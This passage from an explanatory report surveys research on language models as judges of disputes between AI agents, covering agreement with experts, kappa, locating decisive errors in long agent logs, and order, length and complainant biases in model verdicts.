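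The experiment shows that these directions can change a verdict, but not that the models normally reach their verdicts this way. A model's verdicts can also shift as expected even if it is a poor judge. Llama-3.2-1B passed the tests for intention and obligation, but its responsibility verdicts matched the experts' less often than random guesses would.

### The two experts and the missing cases

The human answers came from two social psychologists, who worked independently and agreed exactly on 86.8% of the original 8,800 questions. Yu and colleagues dropped the other 1,161 because those had no single expert answer to compare a model's answer with. This removed about 17% of the Reddit questions, which are more realistic, and 11% of the others.

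The models' scores therefore cover only the questions on which the experts agreed. Grok-4.3 matched the experts on 58% of these questions, averaged over responsibility and blame. If it had also agreed with the same expert on every dropped question, it would have matched that expert on about 64% of the full set, still far below the 87% agreement between the experts.

Part of this gap may come from how the experts and the models used the scale. The experts received written definitions of the four levels and practised on a pilot set, after which the researchers clarified the boundaries between levels. The models' prompts listed the four levels without defining them. A model that outputs "medium" where the experts chose "high" loses accuracy even if it interprets the case correctly.

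The missing questions are a greater problem for disputes, because owners are likely to bring the hard cases to a judge. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), a study of how models and people choose between patients who need a transplant, showed that models can look aligned with people in unambiguous cases and diverge sharply in contested ones. Yu and colleagues' scores don't show whether the same happens with blame, and the researchers warn against using the models' outputs to decide real disputes.

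### Measuring agreement with kappa

Raw agreement can be high by chance when one answer is much more common than the others. Suppose two judges read the same 100 logs, and each blames B in 80 of them and A in 20. If they chose independently, they would both blame B in about 64 logs (0.8 × 0.8) and both blame A in about 4 (0.2 × 0.2), so they would agree on about 68.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is

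κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two judges agree on 84 logs, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. A third judge that blames B in every log would agree with either of them on 80 logs, but its kappa would be 0 because 80 agreements are expected by chance.

The average kappa between the two psychologists was 0.826, and about 0.75 on the Reddit questions. Both were trained experts using the same guidelines, so the owners of two agents in conflict would probably agree less.

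### Rulings on disputed bets

Models seem to do much better when the dispute is about whether something happened. Polymarket is a prediction market, where people bet on future events. If someone challenges the proposed outcome of a bet, holders of a digital token called UMA vote on it. People dispute only about 1.5% of the outcomes proposed through UMA's system, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026).

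Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, gave 259 disputed bets to five models that could search the web. They asked each model three times and took its majority answer. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with the final ruling on 89.6% of the bets, Qwen Max on 89.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 88.0%. Two versions of GPT-4o agreed on 78.4% and 71.4%.

These percentages are hard to interpret without kappa. Wen and colleagues don't report how often the rulings were "yes" or "no", so a program that always answered "no" might also have scored well. They told the models to use only information from before each vote, but the models could still have found a later news story or remembered the result from training.

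The rulings can also be wrong or open to dispute, and a model that agreed with every ruling would reproduce these faults. One bet was on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. He appeared at a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and the token holders ruled "no", which angered many traders. Another was on who would win the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship, which ended with two winners. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) explains that the system allowed only one of them to count, and that people who hold many tokens can influence rulings.

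In the cluster case, the comparable question is whether B broke a rule by locking A out. The Polymarket results give some reason to trust models with that kind of question, but little evidence about how much A's taunt should count.

### Legal experts on simulated mediations

*Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) used material closer in form to a conflict log. AI agents played the parties and the mediator in simulations of 330 real Chinese civil disputes. Models then rated the dialogues on five-point scales for how satisfied the parties were, how far they had reached consensus and how likely the dispute was to go to court. The researchers compared these ratings with those of legal experts, using 50 cases and three experts for each scale.

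| Kappa | Experts with one another | Three models, each with the experts' majority | Models with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 0.344 | 0.229 to 0.358 | 0.409 to 0.557 |
| Consensus | 0.529 | 0.519 to 0.541 | 0.820 to 0.905 |
| Risk of litigation | 0.613 | 0.672 to 0.704 | 0.679 to 0.765 |

None of these scales measures blame. The risk of litigation is the most closely related to escalation, but raters can predict whether a dispute will lead to litigation without deciding who made it worse.

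Agreement between people sets a rough limit on what a comparison with them can show. If the experts' kappa is only 0.344, a model with a kappa of 0.358 has done about as well as anyone could expect, but we still don't know whether its ratings are right. The models' higher scores on litigation risk don't show that they are better than the experts, because Chen and colleagues compared each model with the majority vote of three experts but compared the experts with one another in pairs. A majority vote cancels out some individual errors, so it is easier to agree with.

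On consensus, the models agreed with one another much more than with the experts, which suggests that they share tendencies in judgment that the experts lack. If three models gave an owner the same answer about a dispute, that would be weaker evidence than the same answer from three independent people.

### When people disagree about provocation

People can disagree about a provocation even after reading the log carefully. Some will think that a permitted cancellation can never excuse a lockout, and others that A deserved it. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) discusses this problem for model judges in general. Researchers usually combine several people's ratings into one "gold" answer, but when people disagree on principle, more than one rating can be correct. Someone who thinks that blaming A and blaming B are both defensible also can't record that view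 if the form allows only one answer.

Researchers can instead compare the spread of answers. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) does this for moral dilemmas by asking a model about each dilemma as many times as there were human answers, then comparing the shares that found the action acceptable. Suppose 60 out of 100 people think A's second cancellation was acceptable, and a model gives that answer 95 times out of 100. The model's most common answer matches the majority's, but the two shares differ by 35 percentage points. If A's owner read only the model's verdict, they would not learn that 40 of the 100 people objected.

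Models can also reach the same verdict as people for different reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon (2026) collected verdicts and reasons from people and models on 500 moral cases. The models often gave the majority's verdict but differed systematically from people in how much they emphasized considerations such as harm, promises and whether an excuse was relevant. In the cluster case, a model might blame B because the rules forbid lockouts, while most people blame B because the lockout did more damage than the cancellations. The model and most people would then disagree if the rules allowed the lockout.

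You can't tell from a single agreement rate which rule a judge follows. If half of the people asked blame whoever struck the first blow and half blame whoever provoked it, a judge that always applies either rule will agree with 50% of them on the cluster case, and so will a judge that chooses between the two at random. To tell these judges apart, researchers would have to ask people which rule they used, or give everyone the same rule before they answer.

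## Can a judge find the decisive step in a long log?

The blame tests used short stories in which someone had already picked out the events that mattered. A judge of a real log has to find those events among dozens or hundreds of entries. Engineers have the same problem when a team of agents fails at a job, and researchers have tested whether a model can identify which agent made the decisive mistake and at which step. These tests measure how well a model can trace a bad outcome back through a long record, which a judge of a dispute also has to do. They differ from disputes in that none of the mistakes is a provocation, and some of the logs record a single agent serving a simulated customer.

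### Who&When and three ways of reading a log

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The systems were trying to answer questions that required browsing the web or reading files. An algorithm assembled most of the systems, and their 126 logs have at most ten steps each. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and the longest has 130 steps.

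Zhang and colleagues call a step in a failed run a decisive error if correcting it, and letting the rest of the run go correctly, would have made the run succeed. If several steps meet this test, they take the earliest. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total reading the logs and applying this definition. Each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own answers, and they settled these by discussion.

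The researchers then gave the logs to GPT-4o in three ways:

- **All at once:** The model reads the complete log and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** The model reads the entries in order and decides after each one whether it contains a mistake. The first "yes" ends the search.
- **Binary search:** The model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then reads only that half and divides it again, until one step is left.

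| | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |

These figures are averages over both kinds of log, with and without the correct answer to the question the agents were working on. The model named the right agent most often when it read the whole log at once, probably because it could compare how all the agents had behaved. But reading this way, it named the right step less often than random guessing, which would be right about 11.6% of the time on these logs.

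In the cluster log, a judge using the step-by-step method would have to decide whether A's second cancellation was a mistake before reading that B later locked A out. If the judge read the whole log first, its input would include the lockout, but it would have to pick one entry from the entire log.

Near misses were much more common than exact answers. On the Magentic-One logs, the all-at-once method came within five steps of the experts' choice 43% of the time. That would help an engineer who will read the surrounding steps anyway. But in the cluster log, five steps separate the first cancellation from the lockout, so an answer within five steps could still blame the wrong party.

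Zhang and colleagues also combined two of the methods on these logs. The judge first read the whole log at once to name the agent at fault, then searched only that agent's steps one by one. This raised step accuracy from 7.9% to 12.3%, but used nearly nine times as many tokens as reading the log once.

### What the methods of 2026 achieve

Newer models do much better on the same logs. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) asked seven models directly for the decisive step without giving them the correct answer to the task. Claude Opus 4.6 found it in 46.8% of the short logs and 27.6% of the Magentic-One logs. GPT-4o's best results under the same condition in 2025 were 16.6% and 8.8%.

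Researchers have also built datasets with longer logs. Qi and colleagues' TrajErrBench has 486 failed runs by agents doing customer service or programming. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has 1,140 failed runs from programming, travel planning, web browsing and other tasks. In half of these runs, at least 48 steps follow the decisive one.

Both groups also proposed a method for finding the decisive step. TrajDebug, from Qi and colleagues, looks for entries that conflict with the task, with earlier entries or with themselves, and it must quote both sides of each conflict. It then sets aside errors that the agent easily repaired or that did not affect the outcome, and a model chooses from the rest. RCTA, the method from the LongRCA paper, has a model summarise the log in segments and propose suspicious steps. It then retrieves the original text of those steps, along with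 any instructions the agent had received from another agent, so that the model can check whether the error was already in the instructions.

SOAP, the method in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026), scores each step using a model's hidden states instead of asking the model for a verdict. It runs each step through the model and compares the model's hidden states with patterns that are common across many failed logs. Steps that fit these patterns poorly get a high error score. SOAP then adds part of each later step's score to the earlier steps that the model drew on most when processing it.

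The table gives the highest accuracy on the exact step in these three studies.

| Logs | Number | Average steps | A model asked once about the log | A method built for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, algorithm-generated | 126 | 8.7 | 46.8% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 48.4% (TrajDebug) |
| Who&When, Magentic-One | 58 | 51.6 | 27.6% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 34.5% (SOAP) |
| TrajErrBench, customer service | 400 | 29.3 | 52.5% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 52.8% (TrajDebug) |
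| TrajErrBench, programming | 86 | 119.7 | 17.4% (three models tied) | 24.4% (TrajDebug) |
| LongRCA Bench | 1,140 | 156.3 | 7.6% (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) | 24.1% (RCTA) |

SOAP's 34.5% is imprecise because Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested SOAP on half of the logs. Each test had only about 29 logs from Magentic-One, so a single log changed the score by more than three points.

The two columns also use different models in some rows. TrajDebug ran on Qwen3-235B, an open model, and raised its accuracy from 25.7% to 34.1%, averaged over seven sets of logs. That gain is a better measure of what the method adds. Likewise, LongRCA's 7.6% comes from a small, cheap model. On a fixed sample of 200 LongRCA logs, GPT-5.6 Sol found the step 17.0% of the time when asked once and 30.0% with RCTA.

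A later method, described in *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026), may do slightly better. It starts from the final result and works backwards, linking steps through handoffs between agents and through recurring numbers or names. Luo, Ling and Fang report that it beat the best of ten other methods by 1.8 to 3.3 percentage points on Who&When and LongRCA, with far fewer tokens, but RCTA was not one of the ten.

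Even the best of these judges would pick the wrong step in most of the long logs. They are better at identifying the agent at fault. RCTA identified the right agent in 51.1% of the LongRCA logs, but always choosing the role most often at fault in each kind of task would have been right in 40.3%.

### Why long logs are harder

All three original methods fell to nearly 0% step accuracy on the longest Who&When logs, which have 93 to 130 steps. Qi and colleagues found a similar decline with newer models. The methods they compared with TrajDebug were right about 35% to 50% of the time on short logs and less than 15% of the time on the longest. TrajDebug stayed above 20% on the longest logs.

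A long log contains more mistakes to choose from, which is one reason the decisive step is hard to find. Qi and colleagues had annotators mark every error in 50 failed logs. They found 381, or 7.6 per log, although each log had only one decisive error. The agents later repaired 62% of the others, and 7% were never repaired but had no consequences. The remaining 31% lasted until the end of the run. A judge can therefore point to a real mistake, explain correctly why it was a mistake, and still be wrong about what caused the failure.

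The consequences of a mistake can also be easier to notice than the mistake itself. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues give the example of an agent that clicks the wrong link and then spends many steps trying to recover. The failed attempts look worse than the click, so a method that scores each step separately will tend to choose one of them. SOAP passes scores back to earlier steps to correct for this.

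Length alone may not explain the errors, because long logs usually come from different tasks than short ones, and Zhang, Feng and colleagues don't claim that it does. Every method they tested did best on the shortest LongRCA logs, but accuracy did not fall steadily as the logs got longer. RCTA's accuracy rose from 18.6% in the second-longest group to 23.6% in the longest.

People find these logs difficult too. When two annotators independently read the same LongRCA log, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and in 38.1% of the pairs their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Experts then reviewed the disagreements and settled on one answer for each log. RCTA's 24.1% is agreement with those final answers, and a single annotator might not have scored much higher. Annotators agreed much more on TrajErrBench, where Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.91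 on the customer-service logs and 0.67 on the longer programming logs.

### Scores that need no reading

A judge's accuracy also depends on where the labelled steps tend to fall. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied agents serving simulated airline and retail customers. A run succeeded only if it left the company's database in the right state. In most failed runs, the agent stopped without doing anything harmful, and often passed the customer to a human. The researchers therefore labelled the point where the agent gave up, which is usually the last step.

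A program that names the last step of every log as decisive, without reading any of it, matched the labels 67%, 88% and 96% of the time on three sets of logs in which most agents had given up. None of the judges or other methods tested did better on those sets. On two other sets, the program matched the labels only 15% and 41% of the time.

Naagarajan and Streif therefore report a judge's gain over the best rule that uses only position:

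gain = accuracy of the judge − accuracy of the best position-only rule

The comparison uses three rules: always name the first step, always name the middle step, or always name the last step. To avoid favouring a rule that happens to suit one set of logs, the best rule is also chosen on a random half of the logs and scored on the other half, and the results are averaged over many such splits. A rule that ignores the content can't have a positive gain if the comparison includes it.

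RAFFLES, a published method, found the right step in 65 of the 126 algorithm-generated Who&When logs (51.6%). Always naming the first step is right in 20 of them (15.9%), so RAFFLES does better by 35.7 percentage points, or 45 logs. On the 58 Magentic-One logs, the best result in the original Who&When paper was 5 correct (8.6%), while always naming the last step gets 7 correct (12.1%). The judge did worse by about 3.4 points, although with so few logs the true difference could easily be zero or slightly in the judge's favor.

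Six of the ten published Who&When results that Naagarajan and Streif checked clearly beat the position-only rules. So some methods find information in the logs, but accuracy alone doesn't show this.

The gain also depends on which rules the judge is compared with. Always naming the second step is right in about 26% of the algorithm-generated logs, which is much better than always naming the first. Compared with that rule, the original paper's best result on those logs, about 25%, shows no gain, while RAFFLES still gains about 26 points.

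### When the judge and the labels disagree about "decisive"

Naagarajan and Streif also looked at which steps a GPT-4o judge chose. One airline set had 39 failures, 32 with six or more steps. In those 32 logs, the judge chose one of the first two steps 18 times and matched the labeled step, which usually came late, only 6 times. In the seven shorter logs, it matched the label every time.

The judge tended to name an early cause, while the labels marked the step where the agent gave up. The judge's instructions asked for the decisive step without explaining this labeling convention. To test how much that omission mattered, the researchers gave another model, Mistral-Small-24B, two versions of the prompt. The second explained that if an agent simply stops, the decisive step is the one where it gives up.

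| | Original prompt | Prompt with the convention | Always naming the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller airline agent | 41% | 85% | 88% |
| Larger airline agent | 5% | 31% | 67% |

When the prompt included the convention, the judge chose later steps on average and still got right every log it had got right before. Much of its apparent inability to find the decisive step had come from a disagreement about which step to look for. The judge still did worse than the program that does not read the logs, and the test covered only one model and two sets of logs.

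The researchers also used counterfactual replay to check whether a decisive step existed. They rebuilt the database as it stood at each point in a failed run and tried the correct actions from there. If those actions could still produce the right result before a step but not after it, that step was decisive.

A decisive step could be confirmed in only 66 of 596 failures, or 11%. The share was 36% for airline customers and 2% for retail customers. In the other 530 failures, the correct actions would still have worked at the end of the run, so no single act had made success impossible. Among 38 failures with a confirmed step, the best rule that used only a step's position was right 44% of the time, about the same as random guessing at 43%. The high scores for naming the last step came from the labels for agents that gave up.

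In other kinds of task, replay confirmed a decisive step in 87% of failures by agents helping telecom customers, but in 8% of failures by a programming agent. The programming agent's share depended heavily on the criterion. The 8% came from asking whether the program would pass its tests after the researchers applied the known repair. When they asked only whether the repair could still be applied to the code, the share rose to 52%.

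A log may not even contain enough information to tell whether a run failed. Given 660 full transcripts, Mistral-Small-24B classified 99% of the runs as failures, although 64 had succeeded. When Naagarajan and Streif ranked the runs by the probability of failure the model assigned, a random failed run ranked above a random successful one only 43% of the time, no better than chance. They suggest this happened because success depended on the database, which the judge could not see, and a successful run could end with the same polite message as a failed one.

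A measure based on the agent's hidden states ranked 79% of such pairs correctly. It would be hard to use in a dispute, because the agent's owner may refuse to give access to them.

### From failed jobs to disputes

The problem with position-only rules probably also applies to disputes. A dispute log often ends soon after the most harmful act, so a program that always blames whoever acted last could agree with people quite often. Suppose people have agreed on a culprit in 100 logs, and in 70 of them it is the party that acted last. A judge that is right in 75 logs is then only 5 percentage points better than that program. Comparing the judge with a program that always blames whoever acted first would also be sensible, since logs chosen to illustrate provocation might favour that rule.

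The judge's definition of "decisive" matters at least as much for a dispute. Under Naagarajan and Streif's replay test, the decisive step in the cluster log is step 6, because B could have avoided the lockout at any time before then. Under the Who&When definition, the decisive step is the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to a good outcome, which is step 3 if a permitted cancellation with a taunt counts as a mistake and step 4 if it doesn't. A judge that read the log perfectly could therefore name either A or B, depending on which definition it used.

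Research on failed jobs also starts with an agreed failure, such as a wrong answer or an incorrect database. The owners in a dispute may not agree on what went wrong, so somebody has to choose the outcome before the judge can look for its cause. A's owner will want to know what caused the lockout, but B's owner may see the two lost bookings as the failure and the lockout as a clumsy attempt to limit the damage. If the judge has to explain the lost bookings, the decisive steps are A's cancellations.

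The parties to a dispute also have reasons to shape the record, whereas an agent working with others towards a shared goal usually has little to gain by blaming a colleague for its own mistake. A might write "urgent job" beside its second cancellation because it expects someone to read the log later. TrajDebug's requirement to quote evidence would not prevent this, because the judge could quote A's note accurately and still need other records to find out whether the job existed.

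A judge that is good at finding mistakes may also overlook a provocation, because a provocation can be a permitted act that does exactly what the provocateur wanted. RCTA compares a suspicious step with the instruction behind it, and a judge could adapt this by comparing each hostile act with what the other party had done just before. But although an agent that carries out a faulty instruction can usually blame the error on whoever gave it, B can't blame the lockout on A in the same way, because A never told B to do it.

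Finally, several acts may be jointly decisive. This is common even in failed jobs. Naagarajan and Streif report that in TRAIL, a collection of 143 agent logs with errors marked by people, 81% of the logs have more than one marked error, and the average is four. Who&When chooses the earliest decisive error, which is reasonable for an engineer who wants to fix the first thing that went wrong. But if the lockout needed both A's cancellation and B's decision to retaliate, this rule would always select A's act because it came first, and A's owner could end up paying for all of the damage because of a tie-breaking rule.

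## Do verdicts change with the order of the parties and the length of their messages?

A judge of the cluster log should give the same verdict whether the question ends "A or B?" or "B or A?", and regardless of how many words B used to ask for its booking back. In 2023, Wang and colleagues documented position effects in model judges, and Zheng and colleagues described both position and verbosity effects in models that chose the better of two chatbot answers. Most later measurements also use chatbot answers.

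### How often order changes the verdict

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents CALM, a set of tests that alters one feature of a comparison at a time and counts how many verdicts stay the same. Because models vary a little from one run to the next, the researchers also sent each comparison a second time unaltered. GPT-4-Turbo changed 18% of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the answers, but it also changed 14% when they altered nothing, so the order explains only about 4 points. ChatGPT changed 43% with the swap and 9% without it, a difference of 34 points. The differences for the other four models were between 8 and 15 points.

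These models dated from 2024 or earlier. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) ran CALM's tests on five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that swapping the order of the answers hardly changed their verdicts. Swapping did change the verdicts of all eight "typed decision models" they tested, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Judging with these models cost about a thirty-seventh as much, so someone with thousands of logs to judge might well choose one.

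The largest audit, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), found wide differences between models. It tested 21 judges and reports a flip rate for 17 of them, which is the share of comparisons in which the verdict changes with the order of the answers. On MT-Bench, a collection of chatbot answers that people have compared, flip rates ran from 3.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 18.9% for Qwen 3 8B. On JudgeBench, which has harder questions with objectively correct answers, they ran from 2.0% to 38.0%. GPT-4o-mini's flip rate was three times as high on JudgeBench as on MT-Bench, while the rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were slightly lower. The study suppressed the models' built-in reasoning to make them comparable, so their verdicts might change less often when they reason first.

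Small models can be much less consistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports inconsistent verdicts on 25% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76% for Llama 3 8B.

None of these comparisons is a dispute, and the sides in a dispute can be much more evenly matched. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) studied how models respond to opposing legal arguments, using 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one judge had dissented. Some models wrote arguments for each side, and other models decided the cases.

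Suttle and Lillis chose these appeals because experts had disagreed about them. When the merits don't clearly favour either side, a small influence such as order can decide the outcome. Lukassen and colleagues found that, in the typed decision models, most of the irrelevant changes they tested mainly reversed verdicts the model had given with low confidence. Arguments about whether a provocation excuses a reply are probably more like these appeals than like a choice between a good chatbot answer and a bad one, so a low flip rate on MT-Bench is only weak evidence that verdicts on such arguments will be stable.

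### What can be swapped in a conflict log

Several things in a judge's input come in an order that carries no information:

- the names in the question and the list of permitted answers
- the introductions that say who each agent works for
- separate statements from the two owners
- the two agents' own transcripts, if the judge receives them one after the other and every entry keeps its time

Reordering the events in a log, unlike reordering the parties, can change the facts of the conflict. If B's threat at step 4 had come before A's second cancellation at step 3, A would have been answering a threat instead of taunting a neighbour that had asked politely, and a judge should be free to change its verdict. A swap test therefore can't show whether a judge gives too much weight to the beginning or the end of a log, so that needs a separate check.

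The tester should also change nothing except the order. Calling one party "Me", for instance, changes the narrator as well. A judge that always answers "A" when the options are "A or B" may favour either the first option or the letter A. To tell these apart, the tester needs four versions of each log: both orders of the options, each with the original names and with the names swapped throughout.

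### A swap test with 200 logs

Suppose a judge reads 200 conflict logs twice, with the parties listed in one order and then in the other. These invented results are typical of what a tester would have to interpret:

| Verdicts in the two orders | Logs |
|---|---|
| The same party both times | 150 |
| Whoever is listed first | 35 |
| Whoever is listed second | 15 |

Two numbers summarise the table:

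inconsistency = (35 + 15) / 200 = 25%

lean = (35 − 15) / 200 = 10 percentage points

The inconsistency is the share of logs in which the judge blamed a different party after the swap. The lean shows whether being listed first is a disadvantage overall. If the 50 logs with changed verdicts had split evenly between blaming the first-listed party and blaming the second, the lean would be zero, but a quarter of the verdicts would still have changed.

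As in CALM, the tester should also run the judge on the same logs again without swapping anything. If 16 of the 200 verdicts (8%) change, the order accounts for the other 17 points of the inconsistency. A judge with repeatable verdicts can still be biased. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge that Norman and colleagues tested on MT-Bench, and it also had the strongest bias.

Studies define the lean in different ways, so their figures may not be comparable. Norman and colleagues measure it as the distance between one half and the share of all verdicts that favour the first answer. The invented judge blames the first-listed party in 220 of its 400 verdicts, or 55%, so it would score 0.05. The 21 real judges scored between 0.002 and 0.192. Qwen's score, the highest, is puzzling because its flip rate on the same material was 0.189, and a lean defined this way can't exceed half the flip rate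 unless some verdicts are ties.

That measure also doesn't show which position the judge favors. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports the two directions separately for models that compared summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order in 908 cases. It chose the second summary both times in 794 of them and the first both times in one. Yet the same model had a modest lean of 0.041 in Norman and colleagues' audit. A judge's lean on one kind of material may therefore be a poor guide to its lean on another. It is also unclear whether a judge that prefers the second of two answers would blame the second of two parties or take its side.

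The way a program reads the verdict can also distort the result. Some programs check which verdict the model rates as most probable for its first token, without letting the judge write an answer. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, looked at 924 pairs on which the judge would have begun with something other than a verdict. Verdicts read from the first token flipped with the order on 89.7% of these pairs, compared with 47.5% when the judge finished its answer. Accuracy barely changed in most conditions, so a tester who checked only accuracy would miss the problem.

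### Why swapping can lower accuracy

A common remedy is to ask in both orders and keep the verdict only if the two answers agree. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, compared this with other remedies on five models, and recorded a tie whenever the answers disagreed. On LLMBar, a set of adversarial comparisons, this significantly lowered the accuracy of three models:

| | One order | Both orders, disagreement counted as a tie |
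|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| GPT-4o | 73.4% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.5% | 60.0% |

Each LLMBar pair has one clearly better answer and one with superficially attractive features, so a tie is never correct. Every disagreement between the judge's two verdicts therefore counts as an error, even though one of them was right. On MT-Bench, where people called about a quarter of Soumik's sample a tie, the same rule raised Gemini 2.5 Flash from 63.5% to 68.2%.

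Suppose people have agreed on a culprit in each of the 200 logs, and the judge is right in 120 of the 150 where both orders give the same verdict. In each of the other 50, it blames A once and B once, so it is right in one of the two orders. If it judged each log only once, in a random order, it would be right in 25 of those 50 on average, for a total of 145 out of 200, or 72.5%. Its accuracy is 60% if the 50 inconsistent logs count as errors, and 80% if they are excluded.

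The judge has the same abilities in all three calculations. The lower figure matters little to an owner who can send the 50 unstable logs to a person, but an owner who needs an immediate answer for every log loses the 25 correct verdicts that the judge would have reached by chance.

Soumik's results also show that a judge with almost no preference for either position can still be inconsistent. When the two answers were identical, none of the five models favoured either position by more than 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. But on MT-Bench, asking GPT-4o to judge the answers in both orders raised its share of ties from 4% to 21%.

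### Two ways to measure the effect of length

Norman and colleagues' conclusions about verbosity effects were very different from Soumik's, although their audit of 21 models included all five that Soumik tested.

| | Correlation between extra length and verdict (Norman and colleagues) | Net preference for the longer answer (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 |
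| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 |

Norman and colleagues used unaltered MT-Bench answers and calculated the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between the two answers in each pair. The correlation was below 0.011 for every judge, so a linear relationship with length explained at most about 0.01% of the variation in verdicts.

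For each of 50 questions, Soumik had a model write a short answer, averaging 64 words, and an expanded version of about 178 words that was meant to add elaboration but no new facts. An unbiased judge should call these a tie. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer version minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. Llama's score of +0.44 could mean, for example, that it chose the longer answer in 60% of pairs and the shorter in 16%, and called the rest ties.

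The two columns therefore measure different things. In natural pairs, a longer answer may be more complete or may ramble, and a judge that rewards length in some pairs and penalises it in others can show a correlation near zero. The answers also differ in quality, which can outweigh a mild preference for length. The padded pairs differ in little besides length, so even a mild preference can determine the choice. Norman and colleagues warn against concluding from their result that verbosity effects have disappeared.

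Soumik's figures are less certain than they look. Claude's score of −0.12 means that, out of 50 pairs, it chose the shorter answer six more times than the longer one. The scores also changed with the prompt. When Soumik asked for step-by-step reasoning, Claude's score rose to +0.06 and GPT-4o's rose from −0.04 to +0.26. The tests date from April to June 2025, and one model wrote all the padding.

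Padding also affected verdicts in other experiments. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) added the same harmless text to answers and reported verbosity scores from about 0.13 for MiniMax's models to 0.547 for a very small Qwen model. In CALM, padding the worse answer changed 2% to 12% of verdicts, while repeating the judgment without padding changed at most 3%.

But padding only the worse answer can miss a bias against padding. A judge with this bias will reject the worse answer even more firmly, so its verdict will look sound. The error appears only when the better answer is padded, so Lukassen and colleagues added a test of that case.

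The padding experiments are the better guide for conflict logs because they test whether added words alone can change the verdict, and an agent or its owner can easily add words.

### When a longer message is evidence

Suppose B's request at step 2 had been three paragraphs long. The extra text would be padding if it only repeated "please restore my booking" in different words. But if B explained that its job had to finish by six o'clock and that no other slot was free, the extra text would be evidence, because it would show what B would lose by holding back and that A knew this when it cancelled again. A judge could reasonably change its verdict after reading that explanation.

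Length can be part of the offence. Forty polite messages in a minute might be harassment, or might slow A down enough to make it miss a deadline. A tester who cut them to one message to make the comparison fair would also remove the escalation from the log.

Before running a length test, researchers have to check that the padding contains no new fact, threat, apology or reason. They should then pad A's messages in one version of the log and B's in another, for the reason that Lukassen and colleagues give. The direction of any effect is hard to predict, because a longer message may make B seem more reasonable but also gives the judge more sentences in which to find fault. Research on chatbot answers can't settle this because the judges there choose the better answer, not the more blameworthy party.

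The test also needs logs in which the longer message contains relevant information, because a judge that ignored both padding and relevant explanations would pass the first test but be useless. Soumik included 25 pairs in which the shorter answer was a good answer with more than half of it cut off, and the five models chose the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time. The equivalent for a log would be to remove B's explanation about its deadline and check whether the judge becomes harsher on B.

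### The lean towards the complainant

A party's role in the proceedings may also influence a judge. In *DRAssist*, Pawar, Apte and colleagues (2025) gave three models summaries of 351 domain-name disputes, without the decisions, and asked which party was stronger. In each dispute, a trademark holder (the complainant) wanted a domain name that someone else (the respondent) had registered.

Mistral-7B named the complainant as the winner in all but two cases. The other models also favoured the complainant, but less strongly. In the best setting, Llama 3 8B assessed every argument before choosing a party, but it identified only about 36 of the respondents' 117 wins (31%).

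Complainants won 234 of the 351 disputes, or 66.7%, so a program that always named the complainant as the winner would match Mistral's accuracy of 67%. Llama's best setting reached 72%, about five points higher.

The true rate at which complainants win is higher still if we count the disputes that Pawar and colleagues left out. They started with 3,681 cases that the World Intellectual Property Organization decided in 2021, and kept only those in which the respondent had replied. When nobody replies, the complainant usually gets the domain name. If complainants had won all 3,330 other cases, they would have won about 97% of cases overall. The models may have learned from published decisions that complainants nearly always win, and then applied this to contested cases, where respondents win a third of the time. Pawar and colleagues left the cause to later work.

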